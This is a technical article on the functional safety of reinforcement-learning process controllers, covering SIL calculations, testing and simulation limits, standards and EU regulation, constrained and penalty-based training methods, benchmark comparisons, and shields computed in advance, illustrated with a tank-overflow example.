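| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ |

Suppose the tank holds a flammable liquid, has no overflow pipe, and the company tolerates one overflow in 100,000 years. A conventional controller fails about once in 11 years and operators miss one case in ten, so the shutdown function has to act about once in 114 years. It can therefore fail on at most one demand in 880, which makes it a SIL 2 function.

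With the learned policy that drives the tank towards overflow once a month, the shutdown function receives 1.2 demands a year, so the right-hand column applies. One overflow in 100,000 years is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which requires SIL 4. Process engineers would normally redesign the plant before trying to build a SIL 4 function.

The same calculation can be reversed to find how often the controller may fail. If the shutdown function fails once in 1,000 demands, the best SIL 2 allows, the controller may push the tank past its alarm at most once in ten years. This is the claim a company has to justify for a learned controller in the basic control layer, and it is far weaker than the claim for a safety function. HSE limits the claim for ordinary control systems to one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. SIL 1 begins at the same rate in the right-hand column, so a company that claims a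 lower rate has to show that the controller meets the standard for safety systems.

### The arithmetic of testing

The obvious way to support such a claim is to run the controller and count failures. If dangerous failures occur at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is

e^(−λT)

To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁷ per hour, where SIL 3 begins, the test must be so long that a system failing at exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of getting through it without a failure:

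T = ln(20) ÷ 10⁻⁷ ≈ 3 × 10⁷ hours ≈ 3,400 years

A single failure during the test raises the required operating time from 3,400 years to about 5,400. A thousand plants could accumulate 3,400 years of operation in under three and a half years, but only if they all run the same network under comparable conditions and report every failure. If the developers retrain the network during the test, the count starts again because the retrained network is a new controller.

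Weaker claims are much easier to test. Demonstrating a rate of at most one excursion in ten years takes 30 years without an excursion, or one year on 30 similar tanks. For a function that acts only on demand, engineers can create the demands on a test rig. A run of 299 successes supports a failure chance below 1 in 100, and a run of 2,995 supports one below 1 in 1,000. The artificial demands have to resemble real ones, because 3,000 overfills at average inflow would reveal little about an overfill with a sticking valve.

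### How conventional systems avoid the problem

Engineers calculate a conventional SIL 3 system's rate of random hardware failures from field records of its individual parts, rather than testing the whole system for 3,400 years. *Safe Failure Fraction Verification and Optimization in Industrial Drive Systems* (Hasrat, Kang and Graulund, 2025) describes a Danfoss motor drive with a SIL 3 function that cuts the motor's torque through two independent channels. The function's diagnostics must also achieve a safe failure fraction of at least 90%, meaning that at least nine in ten failures are harmless or detected.

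Design errors need a different approach, because every copy of a faulty program contains the same fault. The standards call the resulting failures systematic, and only a change to the design, or to how people build and use the system, removes them. IEC 61508 addresses them by requiring a stricter development process at higher SILs. Developers write down each requirement, trace it to the code that implements it, review the logic and test it. These steps don't measure a failure rate. The profession has judged that software developed this way is good enough for a given SIL, and that judgement depends on several things a deep network lacks.

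A reviewer can find a specified requirement, such as "close the feed at 3.8 m", in a line of the shutdown program. A learned controller has a reward function and a training history instead of a specification. Even a small network for the tank, with the level and valve position as inputs and two hidden layers of 64 neurons, has 4,417 adjustable numbers, and none of them represents the 4 m limit.

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an identical adoption of TR 5469, lists the missing specification among the obstacles to verification, along with limited test coverage and behaviour that engineers cannot separate into parts. This inseparability complicates repairs. A programmer who corrects a faulty line can usually show which other functions it affects, but retraining the network to behave better at 3.9 m may change what it does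 at 1.2 m, so the engineers have to repeat the earlier tests.

A neural network's failure modes are also harder to predict. A relay sticks open or closed, and a designer can arrange the circuit so that the more likely failure is harmless. In the Danfoss drive, the switches need power to keep the motor running, so the motor stops if they lose it. A network has no comparable way of failing safe, because a corrupted weight or an unfamiliar input may produce any valve position, including one that looks reasonable.

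The weights cause most of the difficulty. The program that multiplies and adds them is ordinary software, which engineers can develop and check under IEC 61508. The technical report also covers cases where people can understand the learned numbers. For example, if reinforcement learning only tunes the two gains of a PI controller, an engineer can analyse those gains like any others, and the existing standards may well be enough.

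### What simulation adds

Simulation can cover many hours of operation quickly. At one decision every 10 seconds, 3 × 10⁷ hours of tank operation are about 11 billion steps, which a computer simulating a million steps per second finishes in three hours. These runs estimate the failure rate of the simulated tank, which may differ from that of the real one. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the simulator omits something that would make the real tank overflow once a year. That possibility alone adds about 10⁻⁶ failures per hour to the expected rate, more than ten times the target, and running the same simulator for longer does not reduce it.

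Simulation is better at finding failures than at proving their absence. Engineers can start every run in a rare state, such as with both pumps out of service and a valve stuck, instead of waiting for it to occur. If the controller overflows the tank in 5% of those runs, and plant records suggest that the state arises once in 1,000 years, the controller should cause an overflow from that state about once in 20,000 years. Engineers still need real-world data to estimate how often the state arises.

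Egawa and Mariani (2022), in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, recommend simulation for well-chosen stress tests, and physical tests for checking the simulator and finding problems nobody had thought of. Physical tests cover far fewer situations because they cost more and take longer. But they include effects that are hard to simulate, such as hardware delays in a feedback loop or one failure setting off another.

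### Three uses of AI

TR 5469 distinguishes between AI that works inside a safety function, AI that controls equipment guarded by a conventional safety function, and AI that engineers use as a tool to design a safety function. It then divides these into usage levels.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example on the tank |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Inside the safety system, able to make its decisions | A network decides when to close the feed |
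| A2 | Inside the safety system, without making decisions | A network checks the health of the level switch |
| B1 | Development tool for a function that can decide automatically | An algorithm proposes the shutdown level |
| B2 | Development tool for a function that cannot | An algorithm helps to lay out the alarm display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A learned controller moves the outlet valve |
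| D | Outside it, and too well separated to affect it | A network on an isolated computer forecasts deliveries |

The tank's controller fits level C rather than level D, even with a separate shutdown system behind it. The report's own example of level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act, as this controller does. The report allows learning during operation only at level D, so the controller's training has to end before it goes into use.

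A second scale grades the technology. Class I technology can satisfy the existing standards. Class II technology needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. For Class III, no known methods reduce the risk enough. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards' text, deep learning models are more likely to fall in Class II or III, while the underlying software libraries can be Class I.

Together, the two scales make many learned controllers hard to justify. A Class III network has no recognised route at any level from A1 to C, so a conventional shutdown system does not by itself make it acceptable in the basic control layer. The developers can either gather enough evidence about the network to move it to Class II or restrict its actions so strictly that it cannot increase the demands on the safety system, which would be an argument for level D. With the second option, safety depends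 partly on the component that enforces the restriction, so that component needs its own evidence.

The Danfoss drive is an example of AI as a design tool. Hasrat and colleagues modelled its safety system in Uppaal Stratego, a program that combines formal verification with reinforcement learning, and checked twelve properties, such as whether the motor stops after a detected fault. They then used Q-learning to raise the safe failure fraction to the required 90%. The finished drive would contain no learned controller, so its assessor could examine the diagnostics with conventional methods. But the 90% is weak evidence about the hardware, because the learning algorithm seems to choose whether the modelled diagnostics detect a fault. The result gives a detection rate that would meet the target, but doesn't show that real diagnostics can reach it.

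TR 5469 offers guidance but sets no requirements, and it describes its classification as an example. ISO and IEC are preparing a successor that will set requirements, the three-part technical specification TS 22440. BSI's *Artificial intelligence*, from the British standards body, explains that AI and functional safety specialists are writing the series in a joint working group. Part 1 contains the requirements, and ISO/IEC registered it as a project in May 2024. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a notice from the German standards body, engineers are to use Part 1 together with the existing functional safety standards. Part 2 gives guidance. Part 3 contains worked examples and was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

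### What European law requires

Standards like these are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. In the European Union, the binding rules for AI in industrial equipment come mainly from the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed both in July 2026. The applicable rules now depend on where the AI works.

| AI used as a safety component in | Source of the AI requirements | Application date |
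|---|---|---|
| Machines | Machinery Regulation, through an act the Commission has yet to adopt | By 2 August 2028 |
| Pressure equipment, or equipment for explosive atmospheres | AI Act, together with the law on that product | 2 August 2028 |
| The supply of water, gas, heating or electricity | AI Act | 2 December 2027 |

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems include risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Systems on the market before these requirements apply generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly. Retraining a controller on new plant data could therefore be expensive if it counts as a significant change.

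The European Union's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, well before its AI requirements. It requires a manufacturer's risk assessment to include hazards that could arise as a machine's behaviour evolves in the way its designers intended. It also singles out safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products*, confirms that these need third-party assessment. A network that keeps learning in operation clearly fits the description, but it is less obvious that a network with fixed weights does.

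Before the Omnibus, the AI Act's high-risk rules would have applied directly to machines. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object on behalf of the European Trade Union Confederation that lawmakers removed machinery from direct coverage before a replacement existed. Manufacturers may rely on the AI Act's technical standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani point out that a standard cannot create a protection missing from the law. Only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service keeps up to date.

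The objection is partly right. The high-risk rules for products had not yet started to apply, so workers lost no existing protection. But the change did delay protection, since all of the Act's rules would have applied by August 2027 under the original timetable. The Omnibus requires the Commission to keep the level of protection consistent with the AI Act, but as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes, the practical effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

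For learned controllers, the definition of a safety component matters most. It covers a component that performs a safety function or one whose failure endangers people or property. AI used solely to optimise performance is excluded unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Suppose the tank's learned controller is used to save electricity. If it fails, the tank may approach overflow, but a shutdown system is designed to stop the feed. A lawyer could classify the controller as a safety component by considering it alone, or reach the opposite conclusion by considering the whole plant. Better evidence for the shutdown system strengthens the case that the controller is not a safety component.

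These rules mainly cover products. The EU's Seveso III Directive also requires the operator of a chemical site with large quantities of dangerous substances to be able to show the authorities that it has taken all necessary measures to prevent major accidents, and a certificate for the controller would not be enough to show this.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024) describes how developers can build confidence in a trained model, from choosing the data to checking the finished network. It covers supervised and unsupervised learning, leaves reinforcement learning to a later edition, and assumes that developers freeze the model before approval. So even in aviation, which has long experience of certifying software, an applicant with a flight controller trained by reinforcement learning could not rely on this guidance alone.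 Under the Omnibus, future EU aviation rules on AI safety components must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account.

### Should a network carry the safety function itself?

A shutdown function for the tank needs a sensor, a threshold and a valve, and replacing the threshold with a neural network only adds ways to fail. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 also advises against using AI for fault correction at SIL 2 and above, and TR 5469 reports that some functional safety standards forbid AI. Learning during operation is even harder to defend because, as ISO/IEC explain, it moves the function away from the behaviour that engineers tested.

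Supporters of AI in safety functions usually have other hazards in mind. EUROGIP mentions vision systems that detect people near a machine. Engineers cannot write a rule for what a person looks like in a camera image, so the alternative to AI is a fence, or a light beam that stops the machine whenever anything crosses it. Both may be impractical where a vehicle has to share a floor with people. Ståhl and Romani describe a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker and does not apply the emergency brake. They want proof that such systems work in real conditions, and records that let investigators find out why one failed, but they do not ask for a ban.

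Supporters can also point to a double standard. Assessors accept conventional SIL 3 software because of how it was developed, although nobody has measured its failure rate over 3,400 years. A comparably strict process for networks might deserve similar trust, and TS 22440 is an attempt to write one. This argument is weakened by a lack of experience, since engineers have decades of records on conventional safety software developed this way but hardly any on learned safety functions.

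If engineers know neither a safe backup action nor safe limits, another possibility is redundancy. Egawa and Mariani suggest using several networks with a vote between them. They recommend that different teams build the networks with different training data and sensors, which makes the networks less likely to miss the same hazards. If two networks each miss one hazard in 100 and their errors are independent, both will miss one in 10,000. But if a tenth of each network's misses come from a flaw in a simulator they share, both will miss about one in 900.

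The argument from vision is convincing, but it supports networks that recognise hazards, whereas a reinforcement learning policy chooses actions. Using such a policy as a safety function would be justified only if the safe response to a hazard depended on the situation in a way that engineers cannot write down. A reactor that may need cooling, venting or an emergency dose of inhibitor comes closer to meeting this condition than the tank does, but engineers already handle such reactors with fixed shutdown sequences. Until somebody shows a process where those sequences fail and a learned policy reliably succeeds, the conventional safety function looks like the better choice.

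A network can have a more modest role, in which it can trigger a shutdown but never prevent one. The tank's level switch would keep working as before, and a network that also monitored flows and valve positions could close the feed earlier. If the network missed a hazard, the plant would be no worse off than without it. TR 5469 puts AI that provides extra risk reduction, and whose failure is not critical, at level C. The drawback is false alarms. A network that wrongly stopped the feed once every 1,000 hours would cause about nine unnecessary shutdowns a year, and restarting a process plant is itself dangerous.

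## Can a controller learn safety from penalties and constraints?

The simplest way to train a controller to avoid accidents is to subtract points from its score whenever one happens. A more refined method sets a separate limit on accidents and adjusts the penalty during training until the policy meets it. Both methods can make a controller much safer, but neither checks individual actions, and the limit in the second method applies to an average over many runs.

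### A penalty in the reward

Suppose a fuller tank gives the equipment downstream a steadier supply, so the designers award 1 extra point per run for keeping the level high. A high level also raises the chance of an overflow from zero to 1% per run, and the penalty for an overflow is 50 points. The expected penalty is 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 points per run, which is less than the 1 point gained. Training that successfully maximizes the average score therefore produces a controller that keeps the level high and overflows the tank about once in every hundred runs.

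A penalty above 100 points would reverse this result, but only for these numbers. Whatever the penalty, a small enough risk is still worth taking for the reward. Even at 10,000 points per overflow, a policy gains on average by accepting a 1 in 20,000 risk of overflow to earn 1 point. To choose the right penalty, the designers would have to know how risky each profitable shortcut is, and they usually find out only by training the controller.

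Very large penalties also outweigh the rest of the reward. At 10,000 points, a single overflow in a batch of 1,000 runs lowers the average score by 10 points, ten times what the policy could gain by running high. The algorithm may settle on a policy that avoids danger by achieving very little. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a wide circle while staying inside a narrower safe area. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot collected its reward but committed massive safety violations. With a weight of 5, it kept violations low but never learned to earn any reward.

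*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) reports a similar trade-off for a simulated vehicle whose target path deliberately left its lane. A low penalty kept the vehicle within its limits in only 1.8% of test runs. A high penalty kept it within them in every run, but its sideways tracking error was 1.11 metres, about twice that of an equally safe method that filtered the vehicle's actions.

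According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), soft penalties are unsuitable for the hard limits of particle accelerators because a single violation may cause irreversible damage. The survey adds that researchers in the field have still relied mainly on penalties and cautious caps on actions.

### A separate limit on cost

A constrained Markov decision process keeps safety out of the reward. It adds a cost function c and a limit d to the ordinary Markov decision process, and the learning problem becomes:

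maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

subject to E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

For the tank, c could be 1 in the step when the level passes 4 m, which ends the run, and 0 in every other step. Without discounting, a limit of d = 0.001 then permits, on average, one overflow per thousand runs. The designers state how much risk they will tolerate, which they can get from a hazard analysis, and no longer have to guess a penalty.

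A plant usually has several limits, and each can be a separate constraint on the controller. *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) counts one violation whenever the plant's state breaks a given limit. If the expected number of violations per run is at most δ for each of K limits, the chance of a run with no violations is at least 1 − Kδ. With ten limits at 0.001 each, the chance of any violation is at most 1%. *DeepThermal* (2021) uses the same constrained framework for combustion in coal-fired power units. Its actions adjust valves and baffles, and its reward combines efficiency with lower nitrogen oxide emissions.

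### One round of training

When a constrained problem is small and its model is known, linear programming can solve it exactly. Deep reinforcement learning normally uses a Lagrangian method instead, which combines reward and cost in one expression:

L(π, λ) = return(π) − λ × (cost(π) − d)

The multiplier λ is a penalty that changes during training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes it as a learned price of breaking the constraint. Each round of training has four steps:

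1. Run the current policy in the simulator and record its rewards and costs.
2. Estimate the average return and average cost, usually with one critic for each.
3. Update the policy to increase reward minus λ times cost.
4. Replace λ with λ + α × (cost − d), or with zero if the result is negative. The number α sets how fast the price changes.

Suppose the tank's policy can only choose between a normal level, which never overflows, and a high level with the 1% risk. The limit on overflow risk is 0.001, α is 1,000 and λ starts at zero. While the policy runs high, its overflow risk exceeds the limit by 0.009, so λ rises by 9 points a round. After twelve rounds, λ reaches 108, which is above the break-even penalty of 100, and the policy switches to the normal level. The overflow risk falls to zero, so λ drops by 1 point a round until it reaches 99, and the policy runs high again for one round.

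From then on, the policy runs at the high level in one round out of ten. The average over all rounds is exactly 0.001 overflows per run, which meets the limit, but the policy in every tenth round overflows at ten times the permitted rate. If the engineers stopped training in one of those rounds, they would install a policy that breaks the limit. The best solution to the constrained problem is also a little uncomfortable, because it picks the high level at random in one run out of ten. The limit permits that much risk, and the high level earns more reward.

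Real networks change more gradually, but they oscillate too. The update in step 4 accumulates past errors, like the integral term of a PID controller, so it reacts late and overshoots. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel therefore added proportional and derivative terms in 2020. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) went further in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, using a control technique that estimates and cancels disturbances. They report up to 74% fewer safety violations.

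The exact rule for updating the penalty weight λ matters. In one experiment, *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) uses a simpler rule, which raises λ by 0.01 after an episode that breaks the constraint and lowers it by 0.01 after any other. These changes cancel out only when half of the episodes break the constraint. To hold violations at one in a thousand episodes, each increase would have to be 999 times as large as each decrease.

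### Keeping every update near the limit

A Lagrangian method aims to meet the limit by the end of training. Achiam and colleagues designed constrained policy optimisation (CPO) to stay close to it after every update. CPO estimates how a small change to the policy would affect both return and cost. It then picks the change with the largest estimated gain in return, subject to two conditions:

- the estimated cost of the new policy is at most d
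- the new policy's action probabilities differ from the old ones by at most a small amount δ, on average

The second condition defines a trust region, where estimates based on the old policy's data should still be fairly accurate. If no change in the region meets the limit, CPO ignores the reward for that update and only reduces the cost.

Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy's cost is at most

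d + √(2δ) × γε ÷ (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest change in expected cost, in any state, from taking the new policy's next action instead of the old one's. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the second term is about 1,400 × ε. Even if ε were only 0.001, the theorem would permit 1.4 overflows per run above the limit, although the tank can overflow only once before a run ends. The bound is correct, but for a problem like this it promises nothing useful.

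CPO did better in experiments than its bound suggests. On simulated robots, it held the cost close to the limit through most of training, while a Lagrangian method often over- or under-corrected. In one task, the Lagrangian method seemed to work until around the 350th update, when the robot learned to run and the cost rose faster than the multiplier. Starting with a multiplier of 1,000 prevented violations in the simplest tasks, but could substantially reduce the return.

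### Limits on the worst runs

Average cost is a poor measure of severity. Suppose the cost is the number of litres spilled. Policy A spills 10 litres in one run out of ten, and policy B spills 1,000 litres in one run out of a thousand. Both average 1 litre per run, so an expected-cost limit that allows one also allows the other.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst runs. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it as

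CVaR(X) = E[X, given that X is among the worst fraction α of outcomes]

Over the worst 1% of runs, CVaR is 10 litres for policy A and 100 litres for policy B. One in ten of B's worst runs is a disaster, and the other nine have no spill. A CVaR limit of 20 litres would accept A and reject B. Training can follow the same four steps as before, except that λ is updated using CVaR instead of the average cost. CVaR adds little if the cost only records whether the tank overflowed. A policy that overflows in 0.1% of runs has a CVaR of 0.1 over the worst 1%, so limiting CVaR amounts to setting a stricter limit on the probability of overflow.

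The worst runs are also the hardest to estimate because they are rare. A batch of 10,000 runs contains only ten in the worst 0.1%. Some methods assume that costs follow a bell curve, which can be badly wrong. For policy B, a bell curve with the same average and spread puts the worst 0.1% at about 107 litres instead of 1,000.

*Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses the statistics of extreme events to fit a curve to the largest observed costs and extrapolate from it. The method also replays the rare runs that produced those costs more often during training. It reduced violations while keeping returns competitive. However, extrapolation cannot account for faults that the simulator leaves out.

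### What the limit promises

A limit of 0.1 expected overflows per run allows a policy to overflow in one run out of ten, or about 36 times a year if each run lasts a day. The average is also taken over the starting states used in training, so a policy could meet the limit even if it overflowed every time it started from the most difficult tenth of them.

Discounting weakens the constraint further. With γ = 0.99 and 10-second steps, an overflow one hour into a run counts as only 0.027, so a policy that overflowed after an hour in every run would satisfy a discounted limit of 0.1. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) avoids this by constraining the undiscounted total and using discounted costs only inside the critic.

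With a much lower limit, training needs many more runs to measure whether the policy meets it. The earlier limit for the tank's controller, one excursion past the alarm in ten years, is about 0.00027 excursions per day-long run, and confirming it would take about 11,000 such runs. If each training round used only 100 runs and the policy's excursion rate were ten times the limit, about three rounds in four would still contain no excursion, and the multiplier would fall after each of those rounds.

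Bloor and colleagues distinguish statistical safety, which holds on average, from hard safety, which holds at every step. They also separate safety during training from safety in operation. Process plants typically need hard safety in both phases, but standard constrained methods mainly offer statistical safety after training. Violations during training are harmless in a simulator, but they matter if the controller keeps learning on the plant.

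Even the finished policy may miss its safety target. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), a Lagrangian controller for a simulated quadrotor drone had a hard-violation rate of 35% in the best version saved during training and 59% in the final version. Yun and colleagues trained each controller ten times. On the vehicle task, 30% of test runs were free of violations with the Lagrangian method and 64% with CPO. On a drone task with a height limit, the figures were 59% and 70%. Methods that filtered every action reached 100% on the drone task, but most of them were given the equations of motion.

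### A benchmark comparison

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) compared seven safe-learning methods with PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores the cost. They used eight simulated robot tasks at three difficulty levels and trained each method ten times, for 500 million steps each. A method counted as safe on a task if its average cost per episode was below 25. The last two columns show the hardest version of a task in which a two-jointed arm must reach a target without touching marked hazards.

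| Method | Treatment of cost | Tasks within limit | Arm's reward | Arm's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 12% | 206.2 | 105.6 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts a fixed penalty | 50% | 78.6 | 36.4 |
| PPOLag | Adjusts a multiplier | 96% | 18.5 | 23.1 |
| PPOPID | Adjusts the multiplier with a PID rule | 79% | 42.7 | 23.6 |
| PPOSauté | Adds the remaining cost budget to the state | 25% | 21.8 | 11.6 |
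| P3O | Raises a penalty while the policy is over the limit | 71% | 47.5 | 20.8 |
| FOCOPS | Limits each policy change, much like CPO | 83% | 125.4 | 24.2 |
| CRPO | Alternates between raising reward and cutting cost | 58% | 140.0 | 25.0 |

The basic Lagrangian method, PPOLag, met the limit most often, but on the arm task it kept only 9% of the reward that PPO earned. FOCOPS kept 61% with a cost just inside the limit. No method was best on every task, and FOCOPS barely learned some of the walking tasks.

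The percentages count a controller as unsafe even if it barely exceeds the cost limit. On the easiest navigation task, FOCOPS counted as unsafe with a cost of 25.1, while PPO's cost was 100.4. The arm's cost increases at every step in which it overlaps a hazard, so even an arm that counts as safe, with an average cost of 24, hits things regularly. That would be unacceptable in a factory.

Final scores also don't show violations that occur during training, which Tomilin and colleagues tracked for four of the methods. On a task with a speed limit for a humanoid robot, all four finished within the limit, but three had exceeded it earlier. P3O's average excess over all of training was more than the permitted cost. Changing one general PPO setting raised the reward of three methods on a block-pushing task from between 25 and 34 to more than 80, with almost no change in cost, so small differences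 in the rankings may reflect settings more than methods.

### Running a simulated power grid

*PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies a Lagrangian method to a problem closer to industrial practice. The controller decides every half hour which of 54 generators to run and at what output, on a standard test grid with 118 connection points and demand data from Great Britain. The method measures overloaded power lines and insufficient reserve capacity separately and gives each its own multiplier.

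| Controller | Operating cost per day | Evaluations with overloaded lines | Evaluations with too little reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, rewarded only for low cost | £1.58 million | 36% | 7% |
| PPO with Lagrangian multipliers | £3.50 million | 6% | 0% |

The multipliers eliminated reserve shortfalls and cut overloads by five-sixths, but more than doubled the operating cost. The constrained controller cost 21% more than a simple rule that switches on the cheapest generators first and ignores line limits, but 19% less than keeping every generator on.

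The constrained controller's overload rate rose from 6% to 16% when Pan and colleagues reduced the capacity of every line to 85%, and from 6% to 9% when they instead raised demand by 15%. The learned multipliers could not adjust to either change because they only affect training. Pan and colleagues caution that good results on their benchmark do not guarantee safe operation of a real grid.

### Why use these methods at all?

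As with other reinforcement learning methods, a controller can learn from penalties and constraints using a simulator instead of the plant's equations. *Safe Greenhouse Climate Control Using Lagrangian-Constrained PPO with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) uses a Lagrangian method partly for this reason, and argues that methods that check every action typically need a highly precise model.

The methods also scale well. The grid controller has 410 inputs and 108 outputs, far too many to calculate a control-invariant set exactly, and it trained in under nine minutes on one graphics processor.

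For some requirements, engineers want to limit an average. A greenhouse has a seasonal energy budget, a factory may have a yearly emissions cap, and a pump wears out according to its total number of starts. Exceeding the average on one day does no harm if other days make up for it. But no number of days without an overflow can undo one.

Constraint training can still help prevent overflows if a separate filter checks the policy's actions. Suppose the filter misses one dangerous action in a hundred. If the policy proposes twelve such actions a year, one gets through about every eight years. If constraint training cuts the twelve to one, the interval grows to about a hundred years, provided the policy and the filter fail independently.

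Fewer corrections can also improve performance. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) adds a term to the training objective that teaches a walking robot's policy to need fewer corrections from its filter. Yun and colleagues found that adding a filter to a drone policy only after training prevented every violation, but the drone followed its path 41 to 45% less accurately than one trained with the filter in place.

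## How does a shield computed in advance block unsafe actions?

Penalties and constraints change what a policy tends to do, but they don't stop it from sending a dangerous command to the valve. A shield checks every command first and lets through only those after which the plant can still be kept safe. Engineers compute the shield from a model of the plant before the controller starts running, so it doesn't depend on how the policy was trained or how its network is structured.

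For the tank with its fast valve, the shield can check an action with one line of arithmetic. At 3.95 m and full inflow, the next level is 3.95 + 5 × (0.03 − outflow), so the valve must pass at least 0.02 m³/s to keep the level within 4 m. If the policy proposes 0.01 m³/s, the shield replaces it with a safe value, but it leaves a proposal of 0.03 m³/s unchanged. Between 1.15 and 3.85 m the shield never acts, because no valve position can take the level past a limit within one step.

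### Why looking one step ahead is not enough

That check works only because the valve can reach any position immediately. Suppose instead that the valve is slower than the slow valve described earlier, and its flow can change by only 0.005 m³/s per step. The valve is shut, the inflow is at its maximum, and the controller starts opening the valve as fast as it can.

| Step | Outflow (m³/s) | Rise in this step | Total rise |
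|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.125 m | 0.125 m |
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.100 m | 0.225 m |
| 3 | 0.015 | 0.075 m | 0.300 m |
| 4 | 0.020 | 0.050 m | 0.350 m |
| 5 | 0.025 | 0.025 m | 0.375 m |
| 6 | 0.030 | 0 | 0.375 m |

The level rises 0.375 m before the outflow matches the inflow. So if the level is above 3.625 m with the valve shut, no action can keep it within the safe limit if the inflow stays high.

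A one-step check misses this. At 3.7 m it lets the policy keep the valve shut, because the next level will be at most 3.85 m. One step later it accepts opening the valve to 0.005, which gives 3.975 m. It detects the problem only at that point, when every available action leads past 4 m. A proper shield has to step in at 3.475 m, because one more step with the valve shut could bring the level to 3.625 m.

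### Solving the game

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, describe how to compute such a shield automatically. The engineer first writes the safety rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. The tank's rule is

G(level ≥ 1) ∧ G(level ≤ 4)

where G means "at every step" and ∧ means "and". A rule can also cover timing, for example that a valve must stay open for three seconds once it has opened. It must be a rule whose violations always show up within a finite time. "The tank never overflows" qualifies. "Somebody eventually cleans the tank" does not, since there is never a moment at which it has definitely failed.

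The next step is to build a finite model of the tank. If the slow valve has nine positions, from 0 to 0.04 in steps of 0.005, and the model divides the level into centimetres, there are 300 × 9 = 2,700 safe states. In each state the controller can close the valve by one position, hold it or open it by one. For every state and action, the model lists all next states that some permitted inflow could produce, and it needs no probabilities. The model must include every transition that happens in the real tank, but it may also include others.

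A program then treats the model as a game between the controller, which picks an action, and an opponent, which represents the inflow and picks the worst of the listed next states. The program starts with all the safe states and removes every state from which the opponent can force a move outside the set, whatever the controller does. Each removal can make other states fail the same test, so the program repeats the pass until nothing changes. In exact arithmetic, the highest remaining level for a shut valve falls from 4 m to 3.875, 3.775, 3.7, 3.65 and 3.625 m over five passes, and the sixth pass removes nothing.

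The surviving states form the winning region W, which is the largest control-invariant set of the finite model. The shield is a table that gives, for each state s in W,

allowed(s) = {actions a for which every possible next state lies in W}

Every state in W has at least one such action, so the shield always has an action to allow. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield blocks an action only if, in some plant consistent with the model, that action could lead to a violation that nothing can prevent. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) states that the computing time grows in proportion to the size of the model.

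Alshiekh and colleagues also use a tank as their example. It holds 100 litres of hot water, loses up to 1 litre per second, and gains 1 to 2 litres per second when its inflow valve is open. The valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The game has 602 states, and its solution blocks opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and the model counts anything above 99 as too full. The program derived the 93-litre limit from the rule and the flow rates, so nobody had to enter it by hand, which is a real advantage on a plant where timing rules interact in less obvious ways.

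### During training or afterwards

A shield can give the policy a list of allowed actions, or it can replace the policy's chosen action if that action is unsafe. Several standard algorithms, including PPO, have versions that accept such a list. Replacing actions is easier to add to an existing controller, because the policy does not have to be modified.

The controller's performance also depends on when the shield is switched on. Brorholt and colleagues call a shield that is active throughout training a pre-shield, and one that engineers add to a finished policy a post-shield. They compared the two on a simulated car that has to follow another as closely as possible without hitting it. The average penalty was 6,912 with a pre-shield and 11,371 with a post-shield. Choosing better replacement actions lowered the post-shield penalty only to 10,768.

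The likely reason is that a policy trained without a shield learns to rely on actions that the shield later blocks. If a tank policy had learned to hold the level at 3.8 m with the valve nearly shut, the shield would constantly override it and move the tank into states that the policy had not encountered in training.

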